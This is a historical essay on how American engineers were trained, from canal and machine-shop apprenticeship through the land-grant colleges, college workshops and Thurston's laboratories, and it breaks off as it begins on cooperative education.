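# How American engineers have been trained: shop apprenticeship, engineering science and the return of design

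## The first routes into engineering and the terms of the debate

*The Professional Engineer* (Brown, 1936) defines engineering as the art of putting the materials and power found in nature to human use. Until about 1870 most American engineers learned it on canals and railways or in machine shops. Over the following half-century colleges took over much of the training, and since then their teachers have twice changed their minds about what a college course should contain. For some 150 years American engineers have argued over which parts of the work can be taught in a classroom and which can be learned only by doing them.

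The country began with very little engineering knowledge of either sort. In 1793 a company set out to build a 27-mile canal between Lowell and Boston, and hired Loammi Baldwin, a cabinetmaker and surveyor, as its engineer. *European Contributions to American Engineering Education* (Seely, 1999) describes the problems that followed. The canal bed leaked, nobody knew how to design a lock, and one six-mile stretch was 41 feet off level. The company sent for William Weston, an Englishman with no formal schooling but long experience on British canals. During an eight-week visit in 1794, Weston taught Baldwin to line the bed with puddled clay (clay worked wet until it holds water), introduced him to natural cement mortar and new surveying instruments, and urged him to build the locks in stone. The canal never prospered, but Weston had been the best teacher available, and for decades afterwards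 Americans took unschooled engineers like him as their models. Yet in 1830 John Jervis, a canal engineer who had himself learned in the field, complained of "a great deficiency in scientific knowledge" among even his most eminent colleagues.

### Routes before 1870

Engineers ordinarily trained by apprenticeship, working under an experienced practitioner and gradually taking on more responsibility. Civil engineers, who build canals, railways, bridges and waterworks, trained outdoors. Their main training ground was the 363-mile Erie Canal, which opened in 1825 after eight years of construction. According to Mann's *A Study of Engineering Education* (1918), a report requested by the national engineering societies, three self-trained Americans directed the work. A young man might start there by cutting trees and, if he did well, end up in charge of a section. Elsewhere the arrangement could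 be more commercial. Seely notes that one well-known engineer charged each of his "young gentlemen" $200 a year and paid them for their work. The civil engineers trained this way were mostly independent consultants, gentlemen whose standing rested on the public works they had built.

Seely says that every mechanical engineer in this period served an apprenticeship in a machine shop. Mann found it difficult to name one with special schooling among the many men who built the country's locomotives, steam engines, machine tools and farm machinery. The historian Monte Calvert later gave the name shop culture to the belief that mechanical engineers are formed in the machine shop, among its owners and masters. Its ideal engineer was an entrepreneur. Downey (2007), in *Low Cost, Mass Use*, a study of how American engineering training has fitted the country's changing idea of progress, adds that shop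 men expected the apprenticeship to bring out talent that a man already had.

Formal schooling began with the army. Around 1800, "engineer" still mostly meant a military officer (Kmiec, *Displacement and Equilibrium*, 2012). Congress founded the Military Academy at West Point in 1802, initially with ten cadets, partly to end the army's dependence on European advisers. It became a serious engineering school only after 1817, under superintendent Sylvanus Thayer, who had just been in Paris studying French engineering schools and buying more than a thousand French books. Thayer cut back drill, adopted French textbooks throughout, and gave more time to solving problems than to abstract science.

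A law of 1824 let the President lend army engineers to private canal and railway projects. Many officers served just long enough to build a reputation, then resigned to practise for themselves. Seely reports that 231 of the 940 men who graduated from West Point between 1802 and 1837, about one in four, worked as private civil engineers at some point. West Point trained its engineers as officers with a scientific education, well suited to planning very large works. Under the French system, they would have gone on to run public works for the state, but Downey doubts that the United States could ever have followed that model, because Americans distrusted large state-sponsored projects.

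The Rensselaer School opened in Troy, New York, in 1824 to prepare students and teachers in science and its uses in farming. It added lectures on civil engineering in 1828 and a one-year programme in 1835, but devoted itself to engineering only in 1850, with two Paris schools as its explicit models. It trained civil engineers for private employment, giving them a scientific education instead of the Latin and Greek taught at ordinary colleges. Harvard and Yale set up scientific schools beside their older colleges in the late 1840s, and other polytechnics (separate schools for technical subjects) opened in Philadelphia in 1853 and Brooklyn in 1855.

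The number of engineering schools in this period depends on what one counts. Mann found four in 1860, and the National Academies' *Evolution of American Engineering* gives six for 1862. Both figures leave out much of the teaching that Reynolds (1992) found for *The Education of Engineers in America before the Morrill Act of 1862*. He went through the histories of dozens of colleges and found many that had taught some engineering or surveying, often as a few courses that led to no degree. He thought it conceivable that many supposedly self-trained engineers had learned some of their skills in such classes. If he is right, the practical men and the schooled men of the early period were less separate than their later admirers claimed.

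### What the Morrill Act changed

In 1862, during the Civil War, Congress passed the Morrill Act, which offered each state 30,000 acres of federal land for every member it had in Congress, to support a college for agriculture and "the mechanic arts". People at the time read that phrase as a call for highly practical teaching. Most states took several years to act, and then many acted at once. Mann counts 17 engineering schools in 1870 and 41 a year later. Downey, using Reynolds's figures, gives 70 engineering programmes by 1872 and 84 by 1880. By 1918 there were 126.

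The number of practising engineers also grew, from 40,000 in 1900 to 134,000 in 1920, according to Downey. The number of schools had risen fivefold in the 1870s, but on Mann's figures the yearly number of engineering graduates per million Americans rose only from three to four in that decade. It reached 17 in 1900 and 36 in 1910. Many of the early land-grant colleges were engineering schools mainly in name. At Texas A&M, for example, a boy who had finished ninth grade could enrol, and the teaching included elementary blacksmithing and carpentry. At many schools in the 1870s, as few as 10 percent of freshmen finished the course.

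The Act does not account for the whole expansion. Only 46 of the 126 engineering schools in 1918 were land-grant colleges, though these were the larger ones. In the enrolment figures that Seely reproduces for 1900, they had about two thirds of all engineering students and three quarters of those in mechanical engineering, a branch whose engineers had previously trained outside schools. Changes in industry also contributed to the expansion. Between 1820 and 1870, Brown notes, the share of the working population in manufacturing, trade and transport rose from 17 to 31 per cent, and machinery became harder to understand without some science.

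Downey goes further and argues that none of the older routes could have supplied the engineers American industry came to want. Companies that made goods cheaply and in large volumes needed many competent employees, but the apprenticeships, the polytechnics and West Point had all set out to form an elite. The land-grant colleges took average students and built up their abilities. The argument fits the dates well, but Downey admits that he has shown only a correlation and that his account would need many more cases to be persuasive.

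According to ASEE Prism, the magazine of the American Society for Engineering Education, 5 per cent of engineers had university training in 1871, and most did by the 1910s. A majority is barely possible given the number of degrees granted. American schools had awarded about 55,000 engineering degrees by 1915 and were adding some 4,300 a year. Even if every graduate had still been working as an engineer in 1920, they would have made up about 57 per cent of Downey's 134,000 engineers. Unless students who left without a degree also count as university-trained, a great many American engineers were still learning the work on the job well into the twentieth century.

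### The societies and the accreditors

Four names turn up at every stage of the dispute, and two of them belong to the same organisation at different dates.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, thirty people attended its first meeting at the New York offices of the magazine *American Machinist*, and the steel engineer Alexander Lyman Holley chaired it. The founders were prominent machine builders, and their early work was to standardise tools, machine parts and working practices. Shop owners largely controlled the society, but they chose Robert Thurston as its first president. Thurston was a professor at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey and the leading advocate of training mechanical engineers in schools.

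In 1893, a group of engineering teachers who had come to Chicago for the World's Fair formed the Society for the Promotion of Engineering Education (SPEE), which became the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE) in 1946. William Burr, a civil engineering professor at Columbia, argued at the outset that graduates needed mathematics and science, a broad liberal education and a good acquaintance with applied skills. The society has tried ever since to fit all of that into four years. It cannot tell colleges what to teach, and has worked mostly through large studies of the curriculum. Mann's report grew out of one of its resolutions, and the Grinter report of 1955, which moved engineering courses towards science, came from one of its committees.

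Real leverage over the colleges came with accreditation, the periodic outside approval of a degree programme. In 1932 seven bodies, including ASME and SPEE, set up the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD). The council evaluated its first programmes in 1936, and by the following year it had approved 374 of the country's 626 engineering curricula. It was renamed the Accreditation Board for Engineering and Technology in 1980 and has been called simply ABET since 2005. ABET's *History* says that the licensing of professional engineers has relied on its standards from the start. A college that ignores ABET's criteria therefore puts its graduates at a disadvantage, and a change in those criteria can alter teaching across the country within a few years.

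### What an engineer knows

Much of the debate is about what engineering knowledge is, and participants have tended to use the same few words to mean different things.

Tacit knowledge is what a person knows and uses but cannot fully put into words. People usually acquire it by practicing beside someone who already has it. For example, a fitter tightening a bolt can feel through the wrench that another quarter-turn will strip the thread. He would have trouble writing down what he feels, and an apprentice could read the description many times and still strip the bolt.

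Engineering judgement is the ability to decide well when rules and calculations do not settle the matter, and it includes seeing that a calculated answer is wrong. Suppose a computer program calculates that a steel beam 45 millimetres deep will carry an office floor across a span of nine metres. An experienced structural engineer knows before checking that the depth should be near 450 millimetres, and looks for a misplaced decimal point. Practising engineers have long valued this ability. When the engineering societies canvassed the profession for Mann's study, engineers ranked six qualities by importance, placing judgement third, after character and resourcefulness, and technique last.

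Engineering science consists of scientific principles organised around engineering problems. Its standard subjects are thermodynamics, fluid mechanics and the mechanics of solids. An engineer can use fluid mechanics to calculate how much pressure water loses to friction in a mile of pipe of a given width, and can apply the same method to an oil pipeline or a hospital's heating system.

Engineering design means devising a structure, machine or process that meets a need within limits of cost, time and safety, usually with incomplete data. For example, an engineer laying a water main for a growing town must choose the pipe's width without knowing how many people will live there in thirty years. A narrow pipe may not carry enough water, and a wide one may waste money the town needs for something else. Friction calculations help the engineer choose, but the decision also takes judgment.

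### The four positions in order of date

- Before about 1870: learning on the job. Nearly all engineers entered through the field or the machine shop. Mechanical engineers defended that route long after civil engineers had begun to accept schools.
- From the late 1860s to the 1950s: schools with workshops. Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, which dates from 1868, put its students to work in a shop beside real machinists and taught them science and mathematics in the same course. Most American engineering colleges kept a practical emphasis until the Second World War.
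- From 1955: engineering science. Linton Grinter's committee recommended that mathematics, basic science and engineering science fill about half the degree, and by the 1960s theory dominated the leading schools.
- From the 1990s: the return of design and practice. Complaints about too much theory date from the early 1970s, but reformers began in earnest two decades later, and in 1997 ABET adopted criteria that judge a programme by what its graduates have learned.

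## The case for learning engineering on the job

When nearly all American engineers learned in the field or the shop, nobody had much reason to defend the practice in writing. One of the bluntest defences came late, from a Chicago manufacturer and former steamfitter who considered all schooling beyond the grammar grades worse than useless. In *The Utility of All Kinds of Higher Schooling*, Crane (1909) described "two ways of making engineers". A technical school takes boys as they come and trains them all in theory. A sensible firm, such as a bridge builder, picks its apprentices with care and trains them thoroughly in making and erecting bridges, then gives any who show unusual ability books on the theory its business requires. Crane expected the firm to produce far better engineers.

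Advocates of learning on the job believed that people show engineering ability almost only in real work. They therefore thought a young man should join a machine shop or an outdoor surveying or construction crew, do whatever job he was given, and rise as his seniors trusted him with more.

### From axeman to supervising engineer

Crane's evidence included John Jervis, the canal engineer who complained of his colleagues' weak science. Crane mixes up some of the dates, but Seely gives the career in order. In 1817 Jervis was in his early twenties and working at his father's sawmill when he accepted an invitation to join the Erie Canal as an axeman, clearing trees from the surveyors' path. Within a year he was the party's rodman, who holds a marked staff upright while another man sights on it through a level. Later he ran the levels himself, measuring how the ground rose and fell along the route.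 In 1819 he became resident engineer of a 17-mile section. By then he must have been able to survey, estimate costs, draw maps and profiles, and manage a project. By 1823 he was supervising engineer for 50 miles of canal that had already opened.

The order of these jobs explains much of how the training worked, because at each stage Jervis could watch someone doing the job above his own. A rodman spends his days with the man at the level and soon sees why the staff has to stand on a particular spot. His mistakes show up when the level readings disagree, usually before anyone has dug a ditch. By the time he takes over the instrument, he already knows much of the work.

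His seniors on the canal had taught themselves, and some of them were very good. Crane says that James Geddes and Benjamin Wright began levelling from points about 200 miles apart, and that their levels differed by little more than an inch when they met. Crane was arguing a case, and the figure may be exaggerated. But even an error a hundred times larger would have been far smaller than the one made on the Middlesex Canal a generation earlier, which was 41 feet in six miles.

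Jervis added to what he learned on the canal by reading mathematics, mechanics, hydraulics, architecture, carpentry and millwrighting during the winters. He left in 1825 for the Delaware and Hudson Canal, where he was nominally second-in-command but did most of the design, including plans for a section of steam railway. From 1836 he was chief engineer of the Croton Aqueduct, which carried water to New York City from a dam 41 miles north of Manhattan. He designed the dam, the masonry channel, the bridges and the tunnels. The aqueduct opened in 1842 and supplied the city for more than a century.

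Jervis trained others as the canal had trained him, moving young men steadily into more responsible posts. He preferred country boys, who were used to living outdoors. Loammi Baldwin charged his pupils $200 a year and drew them from families with money. (The Baldwin of the 1820s was the son of the Middlesex Canal's engineer, though Seely treats the two as one man.) Both men thought practical experience was the main way to learn engineering, but a sawmill hand like the young Jervis probably could not have paid Baldwin's fee.

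### An apprentice in the pattern shop

Mechanical engineers learned indoors and more slowly. The best-documented apprentice in the sources is Frederick Winslow Taylor, who later became famous for timing workmen with a stopwatch. He was an unusual case, because he was rich and went on to do as much as anyone to destroy the system that had trained him. He entered a small Philadelphia pump works in 1874, at 18. He had passed the Harvard entrance examination but decided not to go after suffering headaches caused by poor eyesight. His parents had suggested an engineering school. According to Kanigel's *Frederick Taylor's Apprenticeship*, only seven schools then offered degrees in mechanical engineering, and they had about 30 graduates that year.

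Early on, the head of the shop asked Taylor whether he knew "the rule", meaning a foot rule marked with lines but no numbers. He put the point of his knife on one line and told Taylor to name the measurement at once. Taylor could have counted the lines, but a mechanic was supposed to see the answer. The test is a small example of tacit knowledge, because it takes a minute to explain how to read the rule but long practice to read it at a glance.

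Taylor's trade was patternmaking. A patternmaker builds a wooden model of a machine part, and foundry workers press it into sand and pour molten metal into the hollow it leaves. He has to imagine the finished casting, including its internal passages, and work out which pieces of wood will produce it, some shaped like the metal and others like the space inside it.

Taylor was sweeping the floor by 6:30 in the morning and worked ten hours or more a day beside three or four skilled men. The head patternmaker, John Griffith, made a lasting impression on him. After a six-month break in 1876, he served a second apprenticeship as a machinist. In 1878 he went to the Midvale Steel Company as a labourer, and about a year later he was a gang boss, supervising other men's work at the lathes. Over 12 years he rose to chief engineer.

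Taylor later called his first six months in the pattern shop "the most valuable part of my education", while admitting that he had learned little in them and never became a very good patternmaker. He valued the shock of serious work and the respect he gained for skilled workmen. Both are useful to an engineer who will give such men orders, but neither would help him with calculations such as the thickness of a pump casing.

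The learning was haphazard. Kanigel found that apprentices mostly picked things up by watching, because machinists rarely volunteered advice. One man who had enjoyed his own apprenticeship in the 1870s nevertheless thought that a boy would learn more in a few half-days of manual training at school than in a month at the shop. Some of what apprentices learned was only custom. Taylor and his fellow apprentices hammered every cutting tool to a diamond-shaped point because that was the shape the shop used, and no one could tell them why it was better than a rounded one. Taylor also said that the only reading he did in those years was one book on machine-shop practice, which he finished in a couple of hours, whereas Jervis had read hydraulics.

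### The owners and their sons

Taylor's background was less unusual than it sounds. In his 1967 history of American mechanical engineers, Monte Calvert described shop culture as the outlook of an elite, whom Downey calls entrepreneurial gentlemen. They owned shops or expected to. At the Baldwin Locomotive Works in Philadelphia, a giant firm unconnected with Loammi Baldwin, almost one apprentice in five came from a middle-class home. Parents clamoured for places, and several directors had started as apprentices there. A Delaware newspaper remarked in 1871 that the sons of highly respected citizens were working in local machine shops in blue overalls without losing social position.

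A young man of this kind wanted more from the shop than a trade, and he could learn things about business there that few college courses could have taught him. In a firm owned by one man or a few partners, the person who judged an apprentice's work had often quoted the price and would have to face the customer. The apprentice could see an order arrive, follow it through the shop, and notice which jobs lost money. Taylor also saw some of the selling during his six months away from the pump works, when he minded a stand for New England toolmakers at Philadelphia's Centennial Exposition.

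Shop men liked to tell a more democratic story. The editor of *American Machinist*, writing as "Chordal", imagined the magazine's prosperous advertisers at 18, drilling holes and chipping at old boilers for wages. "They were not preparing themselves to take charge of probated fortunes," he wrote. Some men did save their pay until they could open a shop, but others, like Taylor, could rely on their families for support.

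At an ASME meeting in 1895, J. F. Holloway, then 70, recalled the small shops of the 1840s, where an apprentice lived in his master's house, lit the fire and milked the cow before work. He remembered "a certain community of feeling between the boys in the shop and the master". Kanigel treats the speech as nostalgia, and by the 1870s few boys lived with their masters. Still, it helps explain why shop men were attached to apprenticeship. A master who had lived with a boy for several years knew him well, and shop men trusted that kind of knowledge more than a diploma.

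Shop owners also distrusted the colleges on principle. They believed that engineers were born and that training should reveal them, whereas Calvert's schoolmen claimed to build up the abilities of average students in large numbers. A shop owner could reasonably reply that a graduate had not yet been tested on anything that mattered. Crane said he knew of a firm that had tried 20 technical graduates, of whom 17 failed completely and one was a clear success, but the firm had employed them as salesmen, so the result is weak evidence about their engineering ability. The owners also stood to lose power, because they controlled who became a mechanical engineer while the shop was the only way in, and a degree would transfer that control to professors.

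Calvert's division between shop men and school men may be too sharp. In his account, Robert Thurston, the schools' leading advocate, had not come out of shop culture. *The Advent of the 19th Century American Mechanical Engineers* (2011) disputes this, placing Thurston inside shop culture and arguing that its old-boy network was essential to much of what he achieved. On this reading, nineteenth-century mechanical engineers were a fairly small circle who had inherited their standing from the leading machinists before them, and the quarrel over schools was largely among members of that circle.

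### The argument and its weak points

Put together from Crane and the shop men, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Great engineers need unusual ability, which no school can supply.
2. Employers can recognise that ability by watching people do real work, and can promote those who have it.
3. Engineering knowledge comes from practice, and schools merely store what practical men have found out.
4. An engineer who needs theory can get it from books while earning a living.
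5. Firms that select, train and promote their own people will therefore get better engineers than colleges do, and at lower cost.

Crane argued mainly from history. The builders of Britain's canals, lighthouses and great bridges had no technical schooling, and neither did the men who directed the Erie Canal. This is strong evidence that engineers can do first-rate work without college, but much weaker evidence that college adds nothing, because before the schools existed practical men were also responsible for the failures, including the leaking bed of the Middlesex Canal.

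The written record also favours engineers who succeeded. Kmiec describes the early histories of engineering as hero tales, which the professional societies later turned into position statements on questions such as education. Sinclair writes in *Local History and National Culture* that even the scholarly literature is mostly about the profession's leading men, since the rank and file are harder to trace. Many axemen must never have advanced as Jervis did, and nobody followed their careers.

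Some of Crane's evidence weakens his case. He was sure that the engineers who built the Brooklyn Navy Yard's dry dock in the 1840s had no technical education, because no American then had any, but at least 100 former West Point men worked on civilian projects in 1837 alone. He also reports, on the word of an old and experienced engineer, that school-trained and practical men had each planned about half of the best railway bridges over the Mississippi and Missouri. If only about 5 per cent of American engineers had university training in 1871, as ASEE Prism has it, the school-trained men had designed far more than their share of these very difficult structures. The gap was smaller than these figures suggest, because civil engineers took to schools earlier than other engineers did and the school-trained share rose over the decades in which the bridges were built. Even so, the bridge evidence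 fits poorly with Crane's description of the technical graduate on a tunnelling job as an "ornamental figurehead".

Crane's figures on pay have a similar problem. He wrote to engineering graduates of Wisconsin, Illinois and Michigan about five years after they had left, and got 100 replies. Those who replied had started on about $700 a year, roughly a common labourer's wage, and now averaged $1,700. He compared them with a boy who spends six years in the foundry, machine shop, pattern shop and smithy, and is then fit to be a superintendent on several thousand dollars, if he has "brains and ability". That compares the average graduate with the exceptional apprentice. He did not survey shop-trained men of the same age, which could have settled the matter.

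The claim that real work reveals ability is stronger. Over six years on the Erie Canal, Jervis's superiors saw how he handled an axe, a rod, a level, a 17-mile section and finally 50 miles of working canal. An employer could not have learned as much from an examination. But employers could find ability this way only among the people who got in, and money or connections often decided who did. Kanigel credits Taylor's rise at Midvale to family connections as well as hard work and talent. Field work was probably more open than the shop, at least on a project as large as the Erie, which needed more men than there were sons of engineers.

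The weakest claim is that engineers can pick up the theory from books. Jervis did, and so did Geddes, whom Crane describes as a farmer's son who studied while following the plough, but both were remarkable people. In 1830 Jervis complained to James Renwick of Columbia College that many men who passed for engineers had never inquired much into the principles of what they were doing "or its applicability to other situations". That last phrase points to the weakness of learning only by doing. A man who has lined one canal in clay knows how to line another like it, but if the soil or the depth of water changes, he needs to know why the first lining held.

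Practical men kept making this complaint. Alexander Lyman Holley, the steel engineer who later chaired ASME's first meeting, addressed the mining engineers' institute as its president in 1876. In *The Inadequate Union of Engineering Science and Art*, he told them that neither the profession nor the craft should congratulate itself, given the "embarrassing incompleteness" of the union between the two sides of their work. This criticism carries more weight from a leading member of the trade than it would from a professor who needed to attract students.

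### Why the masters stopped teaching

Apprenticeship also depended on a limited number of masters with time to teach. Downey's totals for the profession imply a net gain of 4,700 engineers a year between 1900 and 1920. If one in ten of the 40,000 engineers of 1900 could train others, and training took four years, each of those 4,000 masters would have needed about five pupils at a time, at least until some of the pupils could teach. That doesn't count the pupils needed to replace engineers who died or retired. A big firm could easily find room for five boys per master, but it would have had more trouble giving them enough attention, since apprentices were already complaining in the 1870s that nobody taught them anything.

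By then the bargain between master and apprentice was failing as well. A new boy cost his master money in spoiled work and other men's time. The master could recover it only if the boy stayed for the later years, when he was useful and still cheap. In Taylor's day an apprentice earned perhaps $3 a week and could get about $12 elsewhere once he knew enough, so leaving a year early was worth some $470 to him. Many did leave, and plenty of employers took on apprentices as cheap labour and taught them as little as possible. Each side had good reason to expect the other to cheat, so honest teaching was a poor investment.

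Growth also changed the work. In 1890 William Sellers, the leader of Philadelphia's machine builders, told the city's Engineers' Club that industry had divided the old crafts so finely that few masters of a whole craft had a chance to practise it. He said the old apprenticeship had become unworkable for the "vast army" of workers who needed to learn only one detail. *The Workshop and the Classroom* (1999) treats this speech as marking the end of the nineteenth-century system.

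Under the old apprenticeship system, an experienced journeyman, a worker who had finished his own training, taught apprentices the full range of manual skills on the shop floor. The Baldwin Locomotive Works began to replace that system in 1878, when it joined with the Spring Garden Institute, a local school, to train apprentices partly in classrooms and under the firm's direct control. The scheme was the first of its kind in the country. The owners wanted to teach skills, but they also worried about young men roaming the city with neither a trade nor an employer to steady them. Baldwin later ran its own programme and kept the word "apprenticeship" for it to recall the friendlier shops of the past.

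The scheme trained mechanics, few of whom would become engineers, but it mattered to engineers because they trained in the same shops. As long as future machinists and future owners had the same training, a boy could start at the bench and find out later which he would be. Once firms taught each bench hand only his own operation, he no longer learned how the whole machine worked, and someone else had to learn to design it. The sociologist Harry Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Under Taylor's system of management, which took the separation further than any before it, planners in an office decided how each workman should do each task and how long it should take.

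By 1902 a professor at the University of Illinois could call technical education a prerequisite for practising engineering, and Calvert, who quotes him, saw some truth in the claim. Taylor, who had swept a pattern shop instead of going to college, came to assume that engineers would have degrees. In later life he often said that no engineering graduate should leave school without a year in a shop like the one on Race Street.

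## The case for engineering schools with workshops

Charles Thompson, the first president of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, thought boys needed something "broader and brighter" than learning a trade and more direct than a liberal education. *Suggested Plans for the Reorganization of Engineering Shop Laboratories* (Green, 1943) reprints his account of the school's purpose. Students would study the usual science and mathematics of a polytechnic and could also learn the essentials of a trade in a workshop. Thompson expected his graduates to reach high positions and thought experience in low ones was among the best preparation.

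People who shared his view believed that a school could train large numbers of ordinary students to be competent engineers. Its teachers could explain a principle in the same term that students worked with it in iron and wood. They could also decide in advance what everyone would learn in four years, which was left to chance in a shop.

The strongest argument for school workshops was that apprenticeship left gaps in an engineer's training. In the shop where Frederick Taylor trained, no one could explain why the cutting tools had the shape they did. Green adds that most factories made a narrow range of things, so an apprentice could finish his apprenticeship without learning about some of the rarest and most interesting tools and processes. A college could teach all of them.

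Colleges without workshops also had trouble placing their graduates. John Runkle, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1870s, noticed that mechanical engineering students who already knew shopwork found jobs easily, while the others struggled to enter the profession unless they first spent a year or two as apprentices. Runkle saw this as a fault in their education. The only remedy he could think of was to build a factory beside the school, but he thought that would reverse the proper priorities of education.

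### Two kinds of college workshop

Worcester built something like a factory. Ichabod Washburn, a local manufacturer, offered to set up a machine shop as a department of the school, which opened in 1868. Students worked under foremen who were also their instructors, and the school sold some of what they made. Green found no sign that anyone had analysed the trade, or the use of its tools, before deciding what to teach. The instructor did a job and the student copied him, as in an apprenticeship, but Worcester students also studied science and mathematics.

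A shop of this kind taught students to finish an article well enough to sell. The school's teachers advised students to spend 15 months in industry between their third and fourth years, according to a paper by Thomas Akins of Georgia Tech in the National Academy of Engineering's *Educating the Engineer of 2020* (2005), so they evidently did not consider the shop a full substitute for outside work. Georgia Tech opened in 1888 with a commercial shop on the Worcester plan. Kansas State Agricultural College was even closer to a trade school. By 1874 it had separate shops for carpentry, wagon-making, blacksmithing, painting, turning, printing and telegraphy, and a student could stay in one of them for four years.

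The other kind of workshop began almost by accident, when some of Calvin Woodward's applied mechanics students at Washington University in St Louis had difficulty picturing the shapes he was discussing. He told them to make the shapes in wood and discovered that they did not know how to use ordinary woodworking tools. Lerman, in *Training Children, Imagining Industrial Adulthoods*, writes that engineering professors of the period mourned the disappearance of "the Yankee whittling boy". They thought that city life trained the mind and neglected the eye and the hand. In 1872 Woodward devised a set of practice pieces, each meant to teach the use of a tool as quickly as possible. He did not at first intend to prepare anyone for a trade.

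A more complete version of the same idea was exhibited at the 1876 Centennial Exposition in Philadelphia. The Russian engineer Victor Della Vos had divided each craft into separate operations and arranged them in order of difficulty. A student at the vise might file a block of iron flat, then file a second face square to the first, and much later fit two blocks together. Supporters compared the method to learning the alphabet before words. Runkle saw the exhibit and realised that he could teach shop skills without running a factory. MIT's governing body approved the plan that August, with courses in carpentry, wood turning, patternmaking, foundry work, blacksmithing, vise work and the engine lathe.

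Speed of production did not matter in these "instruction shops", and that was their main advantage over Worcester's. A shop that depends on sales gives teachers a reason to keep each student at the job he does best, when they should move him to another as soon as he can do it. Other people objected to commercial shops on grounds of management. Ezra Cornell wanted his new university to run large chair and shoe factories so that students could support themselves, but its president, Andrew Dickson White, opposed him. In *Autobiography of Andrew Dickson White*, he recalls telling Cornell that the charter was never meant to cover such a business and that combining it with a university might well ruin both.

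Most colleges preferred instruction shops, and even Georgia Tech changed its approach. According to Invention & Technology's *Shop-Based*, John Saylor Coon, a founding member of ASME, spent about three decades making its vocational training more academic while keeping practical work. But students no longer had customers who might return a piece because it cost too much or arrived late. In 1918 the joint committee of engineering societies that introduced Mann's study noted that the schools generally failed to consider "values and cost", which a commercial shop could hardly have ignored.

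By the 1930s some departments had also stopped trying to teach manual skill. M. L. Begeman of the University of Texas argued that engineers did not need it and could learn it in industry if they ever had to. Texas taught shopwork in the third year so that it would be fresh in students' minds for their fourth-year design courses. Huber Croft, head of mechanical engineering at the University of Iowa, wanted shop courses to demonstrate what machines could do, and in some of his exercises students only watched a film or examined display boards and then wrote a report. Such teaching could help a designer choose between casting a part and welding it, but it would not give him the feel for the work that Taylor's patternmakers had.

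### Thurston's laboratories and his 1893 report

Robert Thurston, ASME's first president, thought every engineer should know something of tools, but he relied more on laboratories than on workshops. His *Instruction in Mechanical Engineering* (1884) reprints the course he drew up in July 1871 for the new Stevens Institute, which he joined that year. The course began with the strength of materials and friction, which students were to measure themselves. They then studied machine design, did workshop exercises and estimated costs. Next came water wheels and steam engines, followed by the planning of mills and factories, with lectures by outside experts, and finally a thesis. Alongside this they took mathematics, physics, chemistry, and modern languages and literature.

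Thurston opened a "mechanical laboratory" at Stevens in 1875. Students could combine theory with practice there by measuring the friction of a bearing and then using the figure in a design. By producing new data, laboratories also gave the schools an answer to Richard Crane's view that they merely stored what practical men had found out. Gaetano Lanza of MIT told the International Congress of Education in Chicago in 1893 that there had been little testing of full-sized pieces under conditions close to those of practice until the previous fifteen years. Thurston said that some of the best student theses supplied data that engineers badly needed and nobody had collected before.

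Such teaching was expensive, and an instruction shop had no sales to help pay for it. Friends of the institute lent the money for the laboratory. When Thurston added a shop course in 1878, he personally guaranteed the wages of its staff. He then fell ill, and the institute's president, Henry Morton, spent many thousands of dollars of his own on the course. Thurston told readers of Scientific American in 1884 that the shop course did not make Stevens a trade school. He wrote that engineers needed some knowledge of tools and methods of work because their success depended on them.

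In 1885 Robert Thurston moved to Cornell to direct Sibley College, its school of mechanical engineering. ASME's *Robert Henry Thurston* credits him with requiring fewer shop hours and more laboratory testing. Over his 18 years there, the faculty grew from seven to 43.

Thurston set out his ideas for the whole country in 1893, in a report of nearly 200 pages in ASME's *Transactions*. According to Downey, he measured progress by how cheaply a country could make the things most people needed, and he feared that Germany, with its organised system of technical schools, would get ahead of the United States. In a paper to the International Congress of Education that July, he counted about fifty American technical schools of the highest class, but he thought the country had no fully representative trade school, while Europe had hundreds.

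Downey considers the report largely a failure, because Thurston's colleagues at other colleges rejected two of its main proposals. The first was to leave the liberal arts out of the engineering course. Thurston valued general education but wanted students to get it before they arrived. He told the International Congress of Education that a professional school works best when it teaches only professional subjects, and that stiffer entrance requirements in mathematics were already bringing in students who knew a modern language or two. He conceded that a liberal education followed by a professional one would take about eight years, and that many students could not afford this and would look for a school that taught the essential professional subjects and fitted in whatever general study it could.

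Other colleges did what Thurston expected of schools for poorer students and kept some liberal education as a minor part of the four-year course. Downey explains that engineers were going to manage people and needed more than technique. Another, simpler reason is that a school meant to train large numbers of ordinary young men could not require eight years of study.

Thurston's second unsuccessful proposal was a national technical university in Washington, which would lead and coordinate the whole system. At the International Congress of Education he said more tentatively that such a university might "perhaps, ere long take form" to retrain professors and promote research. Downey thinks it never had a chance in a country that expected progress to come from individual initiative. Congress had also left each state to decide how to spend its land-grant money, so the colleges had little reason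 to submit to Washington.

### Whether there were two camps

Calvert, whom Downey follows here, saw Thurston as a skilful mediator from outside shop culture who built a kind of school that the shop owners who controlled ASME could tolerate. Kwan-Soo Lee, however, counts him as a shop man in *The Advent of the 19th Century American Mechanical Engineers*.

Thurston's early life supports Lee's view. His father built steam engines in Providence, Rhode Island, and Thurston trained in the works and took a degree at Brown University. He then served as an engineer in the Navy and taught at the Naval Academy, which gave him a third background outside both of Calvert's cultures. Other teachers also came from the Navy. An 1879 law allowed it to lend engineer officers to colleges as instructors, and several helped start courses in mechanical engineering.

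If Lee is right, it is easier to see why shop owners made a professor their first president. But Lee reaches this view partly by counting as mechanical engineers only those who inherited their standing from the leading machinists. Most land-grant students inherited no such standing, so Calvert's account of schools that built up average students in large numbers can be true of them even if he was wrong about Thurston.

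Thurston was less committed to the average student than a leader of school culture should have been. In *Instruction in Mechanical Engineering* he allowed that an average man who followed his natural bent might do well in a shop course, but warned, as a shop owner could have, that anyone without a natural aptitude for the business would be making a great mistake. At Cornell he complained to a friend about the founders' "evident and indisputable intention" to make the university useful to the masses.

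Few people on either side wanted only theory or only practice. Worcester taught its shop classes by the methods of apprenticeship, and the Baldwin Locomotive Works sent its apprentices to classrooms. The two sides disagreed mostly about how much of each an engineer needed and, more sharply, about whether employers or professors should control entry to the profession.

### Alternating study and paid work

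Herman Schneider wanted students to get practical experience in real firms while the college kept control of the course. He had worked his way through a civil engineering degree at Lehigh University and believed this had given him an advantage. Akins reports that Schneider then examined the records of other Lehigh graduates. Most of those who had shown marked ability in their first years as engineers had worked in industry as students, either in part-time or summer jobs or by dropping out for a while.

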